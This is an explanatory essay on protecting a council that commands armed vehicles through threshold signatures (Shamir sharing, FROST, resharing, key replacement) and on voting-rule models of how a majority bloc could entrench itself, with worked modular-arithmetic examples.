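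Under Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, a president disputes a finding of incapacity by writing to Congress. If he is held captive and cannot write, the acting president stays in place without any vote in Congress. The Soviet plotters announced on the radio that Gorbachev was too ill to continue, though his nuclear officers knew he was healthy and had been due to fly to Moscow that day. He could not have contradicted the announcement through any channel the KGB controlled. A council should therefore treat a missing member's silence as a dispute and send it to the outside body automatically. Before the finding can last beyond a few days, a judge and a doctor whom the declaring members did not choose should have to see the missing member in person.

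## How threshold signatures work

A council whose members hold shares of one joint key proves its approval with a threshold signature. Any k members can together produce this single digital signature, which the gate checks against one public key. The scheme uses one mathematical method to divide the key and another to sign with the shares without combining them.

### Dividing a key

Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a curve whose formula has powers up to k − 1. The secret is the height of the curve at x = 0, and each member gets the height at a different x. Any k members can then work out the whole curve, including the secret, but k − 1 members can't.

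The arithmetic replaces each result with its remainder after division by a prime number. With 17 as the prime, 10 + 8 gives 1. Dividing by 8 means multiplying by 15, because 8 × 15 = 120, which leaves a remainder of 1.

Take a council of five in which any three members can act, and let the secret key be 13. Whoever divides it picks two random numbers, say 10 and 2, and writes

f(x) = 13 + 10x + 2x² (mod 17).

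| Member | f(x) before taking the remainder | Key share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 + 10 + 2 = 25 | 8 |
| 2 | 13 + 20 + 8 = 41 | 7 |
| 3 | 13 + 30 + 18 = 61 | 10 |
| 4 | 13 + 40 + 32 = 85 | 0 |
| 5 | 13 + 50 + 50 = 113 | 11 |

To recover the key, the members who take part multiply their shares by weights and add the results. The weight of member i is the product of j ÷ (j − i) over every other participating member j. For members 1, 3 and 5 the weights are

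- member 1: 3/2 × 5/4 = 15/8, which is 4 modulo 17;
- member 3: 1/(−2) × 5/2 = −5/4, which is 3;
- member 5: 1/(−4) × 3/(−2) = 3/8, which is 11.

The sum 4 × 8 + 3 × 10 + 11 × 11 is 183, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. Members 2, 3 and 4 would use the weights 6, 9 and 3 and also get 13. The weights depend only on who takes part, so they don't need to be secret.

If members 1 and 3 conspire without a third member, they know that the secret is 4 × 8 + 3 × 10 + 11y, where y is member 5's share. Modulo 17, this simplifies to 11 + 11y. If y is 0 the secret is 11, if y is 1 it is 5, and if y is 11 it is 13. Each of the 17 possible values of y gives a different secret, so the two conspirators know no more about the secret than someone with no share, and more computing power won't help them.

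This holds only if the two numbers in the formula are truly random and either can be zero. If the person dividing the key never put zero in front of x², the conspirators could rule out 7 as the key, because the straight line through their two points meets x = 0 at 7. Ruling out one of 17 possible keys is a noticeable leak. Real keys use a prime of about 76 digits, so excluding one value wouldn't matter, but a faulty random number generator could exclude far more.

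### Signing while the shares stay apart

If a council with a 3-of-5 rule brings three shares to one machine to rebuild the key and sign an order, whoever runs that machine can copy the key before the memory is wiped. After that one session, the operator can sign any order alone for as long as the gate accepts the key. The gate could not detect this, because the operator's signatures would be as valid as the council's.

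Threshold signing avoids this by having each member compute with her own key share on her own device. It needs a signature scheme that uses the private key only in multiplication and addition, so that the members' partial signatures add up to a valid one. Schnorr signatures have this property, and FROST is a protocol for producing them jointly. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (RFC 9591), by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, specifies the protocol. The Internet Research Task Force published it in June 2024 as an informational document, not a formal standard.

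A small example uses the remainders when powers of 8 are divided by 103. These remainders repeat every 17 powers, so the exponents follow the same modulo-17 arithmetic as the key shares. The council's secret key is 13, and its public key is the remainder of 8¹³, which is 30. Anyone can recover the secret key from the public key by trying all 17 exponents. Real systems use points on elliptic curves, for which nobody knows a fast enough way to do this on an ordinary computer.

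Say members 1, 3 and 5 want to sign. A coordinator, which can be a person or a program, passes messages between them.

In the first round, each signer picks two random numbers, called nonces, for this signature only. She keeps them secret and sends the coordinator a commitment to each, which is 8 raised to the power of that nonce.

In the next round, the coordinator sends each signer the text of the order and everybody's commitments. Her device hashes the public key, the text, the commitments and her member number into a "binding factor", and computes her combined nonce:

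combined nonce = nonce A + nonce B × binding factor.

Anyone can do the matching calculation on the commitments without knowing the nonces, and multiply the results into one joint commitment, R. Here R is 61. Another hash, of R, the public key and the text, gives a number called the challenge. Suppose the hashes produce the binding factors in the table and a challenge of 4. Each member returns

signature share = combined nonce + weight × key share × challenge.

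| Member | Nonces A and B | Commitments | Binding factor | Combined nonce | Signature share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 64 and 100 | 6 | 20, leaves 3 | 3 + 4 × 8 × 4 = 131, leaves 12 |
| 3 | 6 and 4 | 9 and 79 | 2 | 14 | 14 + 3 × 10 × 4 = 134, leaves 15 |
| 5 | 12 and 14 | 81 and 34 | 7 | 110, leaves 8 | 8 + 11 × 11 × 4 = 492, leaves 16 |

The coordinator adds the three signature shares. The total is 43, which leaves 9, and the finished signature is the pair (61, 9).

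The gate holds the public key, 30. It recomputes the challenge from the text and checks that 8⁹ equals 61 × 30⁴ modulo 103. Both sides leave a remainder of 76, so the gate accepts the signature.

The check works because the three combined nonces add up to 8 and the three weighted key shares add up to 13, so the total is 8 + 13 × 4 = 60, which leaves a remainder of 9. A single person with the key 13 and the nonce 8 would have produced the same signature. But no device ever held the 13. It entered the sum in three parts, and each signer's random nonces masked her part.

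The binding factor guards against an attack on earlier joint Schnorr methods. In those methods, a dishonest signer could open many signing sessions at once, choose her commitments after seeing the others', and combine the honest members' answers into a signature on a text they had never approved. In FROST, every answer depends on one text and one list of commitments, so she can't combine answers from different sessions in this way.

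Nonces need as much care as keys. If a member uses the same pair of nonces for three different orders, anyone who sees her three signature shares can solve three equations for three unknowns, one of which is her key share. Connolly and colleagues require each device to delete its nonces after use. They also rule out deriving nonces from the text by a fixed formula, a common practice for ordinary signatures. A council should be wary of restoring a signing device from a backup, because that may bring back old nonces.

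### When a signer misbehaves

A malicious signer or a faulty device can send a wrong signature share. The combined signature then fails the check, and the coordinator can test each share separately to find the bad one. Every member has a public number that matches her key share. Member 3's public number is 8¹⁰, or 93, and her signature share passes if 8¹⁵ equals 9 × 79² × 93¹². Both leave a remainder of 66. If she had sent 5 instead of 15, the left side would have left 14, and the coordinator would know that her share was bad. The test identifies the right person only if the messages are authenticated, since otherwise an impostor could send a bad share in her name.

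FROST isn't robust, meaning that everyone who starts a signature has to finish it. A signer can stall the process by not answering after the first round, so the software around FROST needs a time limit.

Under a 4-of-7 rule, three saboteurs can still delay an order. If the coordinator drops whoever ruined each attempt, the saboteurs can ruin at most three attempts before the remaining four members succeed. If each attempt has a one-hour limit, the delay is at most three hours. Connolly and colleagues mention ROAST, a protocol that wraps around FROST and adds robustness.

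FROST is designed to prevent forgery even if an attacker controls the coordinator and k − 1 members. A malicious coordinator can still stall every order, or keep inviting the same four members and leave the auditor out, so the ministry that runs the data centre shouldn't be the council's coordinator. The members can also do without a coordinator by each sending every message to all the others, which requires more traffic but prevents any one party from choosing the signers. Either way, FROST depends on members knowing what they are signing and doesn't protect against a device that displays a false text.

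### Who makes the key

The scheme's security depends on how the shares are created. In the simplest procedure, a trusted dealer picks the key, calculates the shares as in the modulo-17 example, and sends one to each member over a private channel.

Members can check that the dealer was honest. He publishes 8 raised to the power of each number in his formula, keeping only the remainder after division by 103. Here 8¹³, 8¹⁰ and 8² give 30, 93 and 64. Member 5 tests her share of 11 by confirming that 8¹¹ and 30 × 93⁵ × 64²⁵ both leave a remainder of 23. A share from a different curve would fail this test. The members must also compare the numbers they received, because a dishonest dealer could send different numbers to different members.

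No such check can reveal whether the dealer kept a copy of the key. According to Connolly and colleagues, the members have to trust him to generate good randomness, keep the key and the shares secret, and delete them afterwards. That may be acceptable for a company wallet. But on a council that commands armed vehicles, a dealer or technician who kept a copy could issue orders alone at any time, and they would look just like the council's.

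The alternative is for the members to generate the key jointly. Each one acts as a dealer for a small secret of her own, and each adds up the pieces she receives. Three members can make a 2-of-3 key with three straight lines, again modulo 17:

| | From member 1's line, 4 + 2x | From member 2's line, 9 + 5x | From member 3's line, 6 + 11x | Total, her key share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 receives | 6 | 14 | 0 | 3 |
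| Member 2 receives | 8 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Member 3 receives | 10 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

The totals lie on the sum of the three lines, which is 2 + x. The joint key is therefore 2, but nobody has calculated it, and each member lacks at least one of the three secrets that make it up. The members get the public key by multiplying the public versions of their secrets. The product 79 × 76 × 9 leaves a remainder of 64, which is 8². Each member should also prove that she knows the secret behind the number she publishes. Otherwise the last to publish could choose a number that cancels the others out.

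Joint generation takes more messages and more software, and a mistake in either could weaken the key without anyone noticing. It is still better for this council because it removes the one person whose honesty no member can verify. The shares also have to stay separate after the ceremony, since an administrator who can open the files holding all seven could sign alone.

### One signature or a list of names

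With separate signatures, the gate can apply any rule based on who signed. An ordinary threshold signature shows only that enough members took part.

| | Separate signatures | Ordinary threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| What the gate stores | Seven public keys and the voting rule | One public key |
| What an order proves | Which members approved | That at least k members approved |
| How the gate ignores a suspended member | It disregards her key | It can't; the others have to make new shares |
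| Evidence after two conflicting orders | The names of those who signed both | None |
| Evidence after an unlawful order | The names of those who signed it | None |

Under a 5-of-7 rule, at least three members must sign both of two conflicting orders. A list of signatures identifies those members, and the threat of exposure may be enough to stop them. A threshold signature doesn't show which members signed, so all seven can deny signing either order, and an investigator can't use the signatures to contradict them.

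Anonymity can also protect council members. A member who helps to block or pass an order against the wishes of the head of government may lose her post or worse, and a signature without names makes it harder for him to identify her. Secret ballots protect voters in the same way. But council members are more like legislators than voters, because they exercise power over other people, who have a claim to know how each member used it.

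The signers' anonymity is also weaker than it looks, because the coordinator knows who took part in a signing session. Connolly and colleagues allow the signers' messages to travel over a public channel if they are authenticated, and hiding that traffic is not one of FROST's aims. An official who runs the network could therefore learn the names within seconds, while a court that received the order a year later could not, which is nearly the reverse of what a council should want.

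Accountable variants make it possible to identify the signers. In the simplest, the gate accepts a threshold signature only if ordinary signatures from the same members are attached, but this reveals who signed and removes most of the reason for using a threshold signature. A more elaborate kind attaches an encrypted list of signers and a mathematical proof that the list is correct. The gate can check the proof without decrypting the names, which only the holder of a separate tracing key can read. If a court holds that key, it can identify the signers when it investigates an order, but the government can't look them up at will. The key holder could also reveal the names improperly, so it would make sense to split the tracing key as well, perhaps among the court, the legislature and the audit office.

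Separate signatures are the better default for seven members who issue a few orders a day. They take up only a few kilobytes, the method is old and simple, and the record shows what each member signed. The main technical advantage of a threshold signature is that the gate's public key can stay the same when the membership changes, which matters most if replacing that key means visiting every vehicle.

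### Two ministers and one judge

A constitution may require a particular mix of approvals, such as two of three ministers and one judge. With separate signatures, the gate checks the signers' names against this requirement.

Secret sharing can express the same rule by splitting the key in stages. Suppose the key is 13, split into 6 + 7. The judge holds the 7, and the ministers share the 6 using the line 6 + 4x, so that they hold 10, 14 and 1. Ministers 1 and 2 have the weights 2 and 16, and 2 × 10 + 16 × 14 = 244, which leaves 6 when divided by 17. Adding the judge's 7 gives 13. The three ministers without the judge lack the 7, and the judge with only one minister lacks the 6. Schnorr signing adapts to this easily, because each share still enters the sum with a public weight.

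Another method gives some members more shares than others. A 10-of-18 key with two shares for each executive member and three for each outsider would enforce the earlier rule of four approvals from at least three institutions. Each member would act as two or three signers at once.

Weights can't express every rule. Suppose a decision requires two of three ministers and one of two judges, A and B. Ministers 1 and 2 may act with judge A, and ministers 1 and 3 may act with judge B. The three ministers may not act alone, and minister 1 may not act with only the two judges. Taken together, the two permitted groups contain the same people as the two forbidden groups, with minister 1 counted twice and everyone else once. Their combined weights are therefore equal, so no threshold can admit both permitted groups and exclude both forbidden ones. Splitting the key in stages still works, with each judge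 holding a copy of the judges' part.

A key can be divided to enforce any rule under which adding a person to a permitted group never makes it forbidden. The crudest way is to list every permitted group that needs all its members and split the key separately for each one. A plain 4-of-7 rule has 35 such groups, and each member belongs to 20 of them, so she would hold 20 pieces instead of the one she holds under Shamir's scheme.

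Objections fall outside this class because an extra participant who objects turns a permitted order into a forbidden one. Key shares can't express objections, waiting periods or deadlines, so the gate has to enforce those rules separately. It also has to identify who is objecting, so even a council with a joint key should give each member an ordinary key as well.

### Standards, and quantum computers

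A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out a Schnorr private key from the public key without any key shares, so the threshold would offer no protection. FROST is not claimed to withstand such an attack. The danger to signatures begins only once such a computer exists, and an attacker gains little by copying old orders now, because the gate refuses expired ones. But anyone who copies an encrypted list of signers today could decrypt it later and punish the people on it. If a council adopts a tracing key, the list's encryption should therefore be quantum-resistant from the start.

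The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardised quantum-resistant signatures for single signers, including ML-DSA. Threshold versions are harder to build. An ML-DSA signer often has to discard an attempt and start again because the attempt would leak information about the key. Members of a group must do this without revealing the discarded attempts to one another.

*NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, January 2026) invited researchers to submit designs for signing, decryption, key generation and related tasks. The results must be interchangeable with those of the ordinary scheme, so a gate that checks ML-DSA signatures would accept a group's signature without new software. Submitters must prove security against members who break the protocol's rules, but they need only give a technical argument for security against an attacker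 who chooses which members to compromise while the protocol is running. A kidnapper who watches who signs and then picks targets is an attacker of the second type, so a council should read that argument closely in each submission.

By late November 2026 teams had sent NIST 60 preliminary proposals in three rounds. They include FROST; Mithril, Quorus and TALUS for ML-DSA; and ATMACA for FALCON, another quantum-resistant scheme. The Mithril and TALUS proposals report patents or pending patents that may apply. TORTL covers joint key generation for both elliptic-curve keys and lattice keys, the type ML-DSA uses. NIST had not yet confirmed the deadlines for full submissions, which must include a specification, open-source code and test results. Public analysis will follow, then a report that may recommend further steps, so an approved threshold version of ML-DSA is probably years away.

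A council that wants quantum resistance now can use separate signatures. Each member signs with ordinary ML-DSA, and the gate requires four signatures.

### An election nobody could count

When a threshold requires every key, losing one blocks the whole group. In late 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an election for three directors and four officers using Helios, an online voting system that encrypts the ballots. The three members of the election committee served as trustees, and all three were needed to count the votes. On 21 November the IACR (2025) announced that one trustee had irretrievably lost his private key. The other two had done their part, but the result was unreadable, so the association voided the election and began another the same day.

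This was a failure of decryption, where having too few people able to decrypt means that whatever they locked stays locked for good. If too few people can sign, past orders keep their valid signatures and the council loses only the power to give new ones, including an order to stop the system. Installing a new public key in the gate would restore that power, if anybody still has the authority to do it.

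Each trustee had generated his own key pair, as heise online's *WTF* explains, and decryption needed all of the keys. In the joint key generation described above, members also deal pieces of their secrets to one another, so enough of the others can make up for a lost share. The trustees had not done this, so nobody else held any part of the missing key.

The association had chosen a 3-of-3 rule so that no two trustees could read individual votes or work out the result by themselves. Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that it adopted a 2-of-3 rule and written procedures for handling keys for the rerun. Moti Yung, the trustee who had lost his key, resigned, and Michel Abdalla replaced him. A threshold does not ensure that a replacement is independent. The IACR's notice of the election lists Abdalla as the sitting president, whose post was one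 of the seven to be filled.

Readers commenting on *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) pointed out that under 2-of-3, two trustees can decrypt votes without the third, which the association's old 3-of-3 rule was meant to prevent. One reader proposed 3-of-5, which requires two more trustees but keeps the original protection against any two of them and survives two lost keys. If each trustee independently had a 2% chance of losing a key, the count would fail 5.9% of the time under 3-of-3, 0.12% under 2-of-3 and 0.008% under 3-of-5.

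## Reassigning key shares when membership changes

Council members die, lose office, misplace their devices and change sides, while the key that the gate recognises may stay in use for decades. Three operations let the council keep the same key through these changes. Repair restores a share that a member has lost. Refresh gives all the current members new shares, so that a thief can't combine old shares with new ones. Resharing gives shares to a different set of members or changes the threshold. None of the three changes the public key or assembles the whole private key on one machine.

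### Repair and refresh

In the modulo-17 example, the five council members hold the shares 8, 7, 10, 0 and 11 of the key 13, and any three of them can act. Suppose member 2 accidentally wipes her device. If members 1, 3 and 5 sent her their shares so that she could work out her own, she could also work out the whole key.

Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues (1995), in *Proactive Secret Sharing*, solved this by having the helpers disguise their shares. They jointly pick a random curve that passes through zero at member 2's position, such as x² − x − 2. At positions 1, 3 and 5 it has the heights 15, 4 and 1 modulo 17, which the helpers add to their shares to get 6, 14 and 12. Member 2 combines these with the weights for her position, which are 11, 5 and 2:

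11 × 6 + 5 × 14 + 2 × 12 = 160, which leaves 7.

That is her lost share. The disguised curve meets x = 0 at 11, not 13, so she learns nothing about the key.

If a thief took the device, repair isn't enough, because he holds the same share that she gets back. The members then need to refresh all the shares. Each member deals out pieces of a random curve that is zero at x = 0, and everyone adds the pieces she receives to her own share. If the curves add up to 4x + x², the five shares become 13, 2, 14, 15 and 5, and the key is still 13. If the thief combines member 5's old share, 11, with the new shares of members 1 and 3, he gets 4 × 13 + 3 × 14 + 11 × 11 = 215, which is 11 modulo 17, the wrong key.

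A refresh therefore limits the time an attacker has to collect enough shares. In an example from Herzberg and colleagues, refreshing the shares of a five-year secret every week cuts that time from five years to one week. Suppose each member's share in a 4-of-7 council has an independent 0.1% chance of being copied each week. Without refreshes, a thief has a 5.3% chance of collecting four shares within five years. With weekly refreshes, the chance is about one in 110 million. Refreshing does not protect against a captor who makes four members sign on the same day.

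Herzberg and colleagues assume that the attacker controls fewer than half the members in any period, and they count a member captured during a refresh as captured in the periods before and after it. This assumption doesn't fit a 5-of-7 council well, because four captured members couldn't sign, but the three honest ones couldn't refresh the shares without them. *Communication-Efficient Proactive Secret Sharing for Dynamic Groups with Dishonest Majorities* (Eldefrawy, Lepoint and Leroux, 2019) addresses groups like this, in which most members may be captured.

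### Resharing, step by step

A refresh keeps the same members and the same threshold. Desmedt and Jajodia (1997), in *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications*, showed how to change both. They mention the United Nations as an example of a body that needs this: if it decides by majority and keeps admitting members, its threshold has to rise. The procedure has four steps:

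1. At least k old members take part. Each multiplies her share by her weight, as if the group were about to recover the key.
2. Each picks a random curve that starts at this value and has the shape the new threshold requires. She privately sends each new member the curve's height at that member's position.
3. Each new member checks the pieces she receives and adds them. The total is her new share.
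4. The old members delete their old shares and the pieces they made from them.

Desmedt and Jajodia have the new members apply the weights, which gives the same total.

Suppose members 2 and 4 of the modulo-17 council leave, two newcomers take positions 6 and 7, and the threshold stays at three. Members 1, 3 and 5 have weights 4, 3 and 11. Each multiplies their weight by their share and splits the result. The products are 4 × 8, 3 × 10 and 11 × 11, which equal 15, 13 and 2 modulo 17.

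| New member | From member 1, 15 + x + 3x² | From member 3, 13 + 4x + x² | From member 5, 2 + 6x + 5x² | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 16 |
| 3 | 11 | 0 | 14 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 5 | 14 | 12 |
| 7 | 16 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

Members 3, 6 and 7 hold the shares 8, 12 and 4, which have the weights 12, 10 and 13. The weighted sum is 12 × 8 + 10 × 12 + 13 × 4 = 268, which leaves a remainder of 13, the key, when divided by 17. The two newcomers and one old member can now use the key together, although nobody has calculated it.

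The new members need two checks, the first of which is the check that members use on a dealer. Member 1 publishes 66, 8 and 100, and member 6, who received a 10 from her, confirms that 8¹⁰ and 66 × 8⁶ × 100³⁶ both leave 93. This shows that the piece lies on the published curve, but member 1 could have started that curve from any value. The second check is that the curve starts from her real weighted share. *Pivot* (2026), a design for a different kind of shared-key computation, requires proof of this for each curve, because otherwise one old member could change the key without detection. In the example, member 1's old share has the public number 61, and 61⁴ leaves 66, which matches the first number she published.

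Any k old members can carry out the four steps in private, without involving the gate, for any new members and threshold they choose. Signatures made with the new shares look the same as before.

### From handovers to CHURP

Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) explains why it is unsafe for a departing member to hand her share to her successor. Suppose any three members of a five-member group can act, so that the group should withstand two captured members. If members pass on their shares unchanged, an attacker who controls two members of the old group and two of the new one may collect three different shares, enough to recover the key. A secure handover therefore has to randomise the shares as it moves them.

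*MPSS* (Schultz, Liskov and Liskov, 2010) describes a way to reshare a key that lets the group change each time. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) needs much less communication for handovers in large groups. It hides the key in a surface instead of a curve. Normally t + 1 shares are enough to use the key, where t is the number of captured members that the group can withstand. During a handover, the members switch to the surface's other direction, which requires 2t + 1 shares, so an attacker who has captured t members of the old group and t of the new one still has too few. The members then randomise the surface and switch back.

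| | MPSS | CHURP |
|---|---|---|
| Captured members it withstands | fewer than a third | fewer than half |
| Needs messages to arrive within a known time | no | yes |
| Data sent for about 100 members | 5.3 GB | 2.3 MB |
| Data sent for seven members, by the same formulas | about 129 kB | about 13 kB |

Maram and colleagues report these figures for runs in which nobody cheats, except for the last row, which extends their formulas to a small group. CHURP's handover took about 4.5 seconds for 100 computers spread over several continents, and about three minutes for 1,001 computers in one region. A council of seven would hardly notice either overhead, so it should choose by reliability and by how many experts have examined the method.

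CHURP's fast procedure needs 2t + 1 members of the new council to take part, which for a 4-of-7 council means all seven. If one fails, the software switches to a slower procedure that can identify and expel faulty participants. Automatic expulsion is sensible for computers in a cryptocurrency network, but a council shouldn't let software remove a judge because somebody cut her telephone line.

Later research deals with slow and unreliable networks. Yurek, Xiang and colleagues report in *Long Live The Honey Badger* that earlier protocols cope badly with faults and that one slow participant can delay the whole group. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Asynchronous Dynamic-committee Proactive Secret Sharing*, reduced the number of messages from the order of n³ to n², but their design assumes a trusted setup, which a suspicious council would find hard to accept. Li, Zou and colleagues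 (2026) point out in *Fully Dynamic Verifiable Secret Sharing and its Application to DPSS* that protocols with fixed time limits require membership to stay the same throughout the handover, so a council using one would need a plan for a member dying partway through.

Support for resharing in signing software is newer still. *Dynamic-FROST* (2025) combines FROST with CHURP so a group can change its members or threshold while keeping its public key. Blockchain Commons' *Resharing Shares* describes such features in FROST libraries as experimental until reviewers have examined their security. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) only sketches a share refresh for quantum-resistant ML-DSA signatures and lists what a full treatment still needs, including a way for members to agree on which shares are current.

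### Old shares still work

After the resharing in the example, the old shares still lie on the old curve, which still leads to the key, 13. Members 2 and 4 left with the shares 7 and 0. If member 1 kept her old share of 8, the three can compute the weighted sum 15 × 7 + 6 × 0 + 14 × 8 = 217, which leaves 13 when divided by 17, and so can sign orders that the gate will accept. Blockchain Commons gives a smaller case, in which Alice and Bob replace Eve in a 2-of-3 group. Eve's share is useless if both of them delete their old shares, but if Bob secretly keeps his, he and Eve can still sign together.

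Not every old holder has to delete their share. Desmedt and Jajodia showed that the departed members are powerless if n − k + 1 old holders, the size of a blocking group, erase their shares. In a 4-of-7 council, four members must delete theirs, because the other three then have too few shares even if they all kept them.

Suppose the council expels the patron's three members, and the remaining four reshare the key with three newcomers. All four have to delete their old shares, since the three who left have reason to keep theirs. If each of the four has an independent 10% chance of secretly keeping her old share for the patron, he still has a 34% chance of commanding the system, the same as before the expulsion.

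A member can't prove that she has deleted her old key share, because she could have copied it before emptying her device. The council could issue signing devices that create shares internally and can't export them, then destroy the old devices in front of witnesses. But it would have to trust the manufacturer and do without backups that protect against loss.

Numbering the membership periods doesn't keep old shares from working either. Even if the gate requires each order to state the current period, the people signing with old shares write the order and can enter the current number.

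### Replacing the public key

The reliable way to disable old shares is to generate a new joint key and make the gate refuse the old one. Three former members and a traitor would then hold four shares of a key the gate no longer accepts. Someone must also set which new key the gate accepts, and there are three obvious candidates for that role.

The old key could sign the new one. This needs no outsider, but anyone who can gather k old shares can also sign a rival successor. If there are several gates, the one in the capital may then accept one key and the one at the northern border the other. Herzberg and colleagues met a version of this problem with the keys that computers in their scheme use to identify themselves. If two new keys arrive with valid signatures from the same old key, everybody can see that there has been a break-in. The scheme then relies on the system's managers to restart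 the machine and install the right key.

Those managers are the second candidate, and for a council they are the custodian. A custodian who can change the joint key alone needs nobody's approval, as with the gate's list of public keys, so the threshold rules apply only as long as he allows it.

A third option is for a separate body, such as a panel chosen by the legislature and the courts, to hold a key that can only approve changes to the gate. This takes the power from the custodian, but the panel could install a council of its own choosing. Like the council, the panel needs a threshold, a quorum and protection against arrest. Whoever can update the gate ultimately controls the system, so the founders should design the power to update it as carefully as the power to give orders.

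Replacing the key is harder if each of the 300 armoured vehicles carries its own gate, because a vehicle that is out of contact keeps accepting the old key. Public keys with an expiry date would solve this, but a council that deadlocked past that date would lose control of the vehicles, including the ability to stop them.

If members sign separately, as recommended earlier for a small council, replacing a member means changing the list of keys in the gate. The departing member's key stops working as soon as the gate has the new list, and she has no share to combine with anyone else's. The council still has to decide who may change the list.

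### How a majority becomes permanent

Suppose the gate holds seven separate keys, and a majority of current members can both issue orders and expel members. For one day, the patron persuades the chief engineer to side with his three members.

| Step | Who votes for it | Members left | Votes needed next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 7 | 4 |
| Expel the opposition leader | the three and the engineer | 6 | 4 |
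| Expel the judge | the three and the engineer | 5 | 3 |
| Expel the auditor | the three | 4 | 3 |
| Expel the engineer | the three | 3 | 2 |

The patron needs the engineer for only one day, as with suspensions under a shrinking majority. A single order could even cover the first two expulsions.

With a bloc of three, the patron can gain a majority by expelling two members, the same number he needed to arrest under a shrinking majority. Adding two loyal seats works just as well. Replacing one member with a loyalist is enough, because it gives him four of the seven seats. Fixing the threshold at four stops expulsions from helping him, but he can still gain control by adding or replacing members.

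Some databases deliberately do something similar through dynamic voting, a method Desmedt and Jajodia mention. If a majority of the machines can still reach one another, they may adjust the votes so that the other machines can no longer form a majority. This keeps the database running when a cable fails. Under the same rule, a group that held a majority on a council just once could shut out everyone else.

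The danger is worse with a joint key, because k holders can reshare it without going through the gate. A council's constitution might require six votes to change members, but if four members can sign an order, four can also move the key to anyone they choose. The gate can enforce a stricter rule only if members hold separate keys or if changes to the gate require a separate key.

### Rules that survive a vote on themselves

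A majority can entrench itself by expelling members or by changing the threshold. Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, studied which voting rules a group would keep if it could vote to change them. In their model, members expect to vote on a series of proposals. Each member has her own probability of favouring a change, votes independently, and wants the outcome to match her preference as often as possible. A rule is "self-stable" if no other rule could get enough votes under the current rule to replace it.

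If all seven members are equally likely to favour an order, they all prefer a simple majority, so they keep it. But suppose four eager members each favour 80% of proposed orders, and three cautious ones each favour 20%. The eager members would then most like a 3-of-7 rule, and the cautious ones 6-of-7.

| Current rule | Who wants to change it | Do they have the votes? |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-7 | the three cautious members want it higher | yes |
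| 4-of-7 | the four eager members want it lower | yes |
| 5-of-7 | the four want it lower, the three want it higher | no |
| 6-of-7 | the four eager members want it lower | no |
| 7-of-7 | all seven want it lower | yes |

If the council starts with 4-of-7, the four eager members can lower the threshold to three. The three cautious members can then raise it to six, and the eager members are too few to lower it again. Far-sighted members would not lower the threshold, but Barberà and Jackson's test only covers one vote ahead.

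Some groups provably have no self-stable rule if the same threshold governs both ordinary decisions and changes to the rule. A self-stable combination always exists if the group may use a separate threshold for changing the rule. In the example, the council could keep 4-of-7 for orders and require five votes to change that threshold.

Equal keys fit this model's assumption that every member has one vote and only the number of votes matters. The model also assumes that members vote independently, which the patron's three members don't, and that the same people stay on the council whatever it decides. Barberà and Jackson's result is therefore a good argument for requiring a higher threshold to change the threshold, but it doesn't show that the council will survive a bloc that can expel its opponents.

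### Which purges stop by themselves

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2008) models expulsion from a ruling group. Each person has a fixed amount of power, and rulers who together hold more than half of the group's power can expel the rest. Nobody can make a binding promise, the expelled never return, and everyone foresees what will follow. Each person wants above all to remain a ruler, and then to share power with as few others as possible.

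A ruling group is then stable if every subgroup strong enough to expel the others would itself be unstable. A member who joins a purge has to ask whether she will be safe in the smaller group that results. When power is nearly but not exactly equal, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are stable under majority rule in this model.

The result that seems to favour a council of seven assumes that no two groups ever have exactly the same power. Under that assumption, two rulers are unstable, because the slightly stronger one can expel the other. But if a gate counts signatures equally and two members have one key each, neither can expel the other, so the same reasoning gives a different list of stable sizes.

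| Members | Stable with nearly equal power? | Stable with exactly equal keys? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no: two can expel the third |
| 4 | no: three can expel the fourth | yes |
| 5 | no | no |
| 6 | no | no |
| 7 | yes | no: four can expel three |
| 8 | no | yes |

With exactly equal keys, a council of seven can shrink to four and then stop, because if three of the four expelled the other member, two of those three could then expel the third. A council of eight would be stable from the start, but it could split four to four.

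The prediction for equal keys is fragile. If all the members are alike, none of the three knows which of them would be expelled next, and a gambler might take the risk. Members with equal keys can also differ in power, since the chief of the armed forces has soldiers and the auditor does not. A higher threshold doesn't rule out expulsions either. If an expulsion takes more than two-thirds of the current members, five of the seven can expel the other two by the same reasoning.

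After two expulsions, the patron's bloc has three of the five remaining votes and needs no others, so an engineer who foresees this should refuse to help the patron. In the model, the four outsiders do better to expel the bloc, because they would then be four equals with reason to leave one another alone. In practice, outsiders may be frightened or bribed, or may believe the patron's promises. The model also assumes that expelled members lose all their power, but they may keep old key shares or friends in the army.

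### Making membership harder to change

The most direct remedy is a higher threshold for changing members than for giving orders. If replacing a member takes six of seven votes, the patron needs three of the four outsiders instead of one. But any two members can then block every replacement, even of someone who has died, and the patron's three members can block their own removal. If a replacement takes five votes, the patron needs two outsiders, and it takes three members to block a change.

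The gate could hold every change to the list of members for 30 days, with the existing members keeping their votes in the meantime. This would give the engineer time to change her mind and the opposition leader time to go to court or to the newspapers. But a majority that can give ordinary orders can use those 30 days to send armoured vehicles to the court. The delay is therefore useful only if the majority can't use its orders during that time to silence the people the delay is meant to alert.

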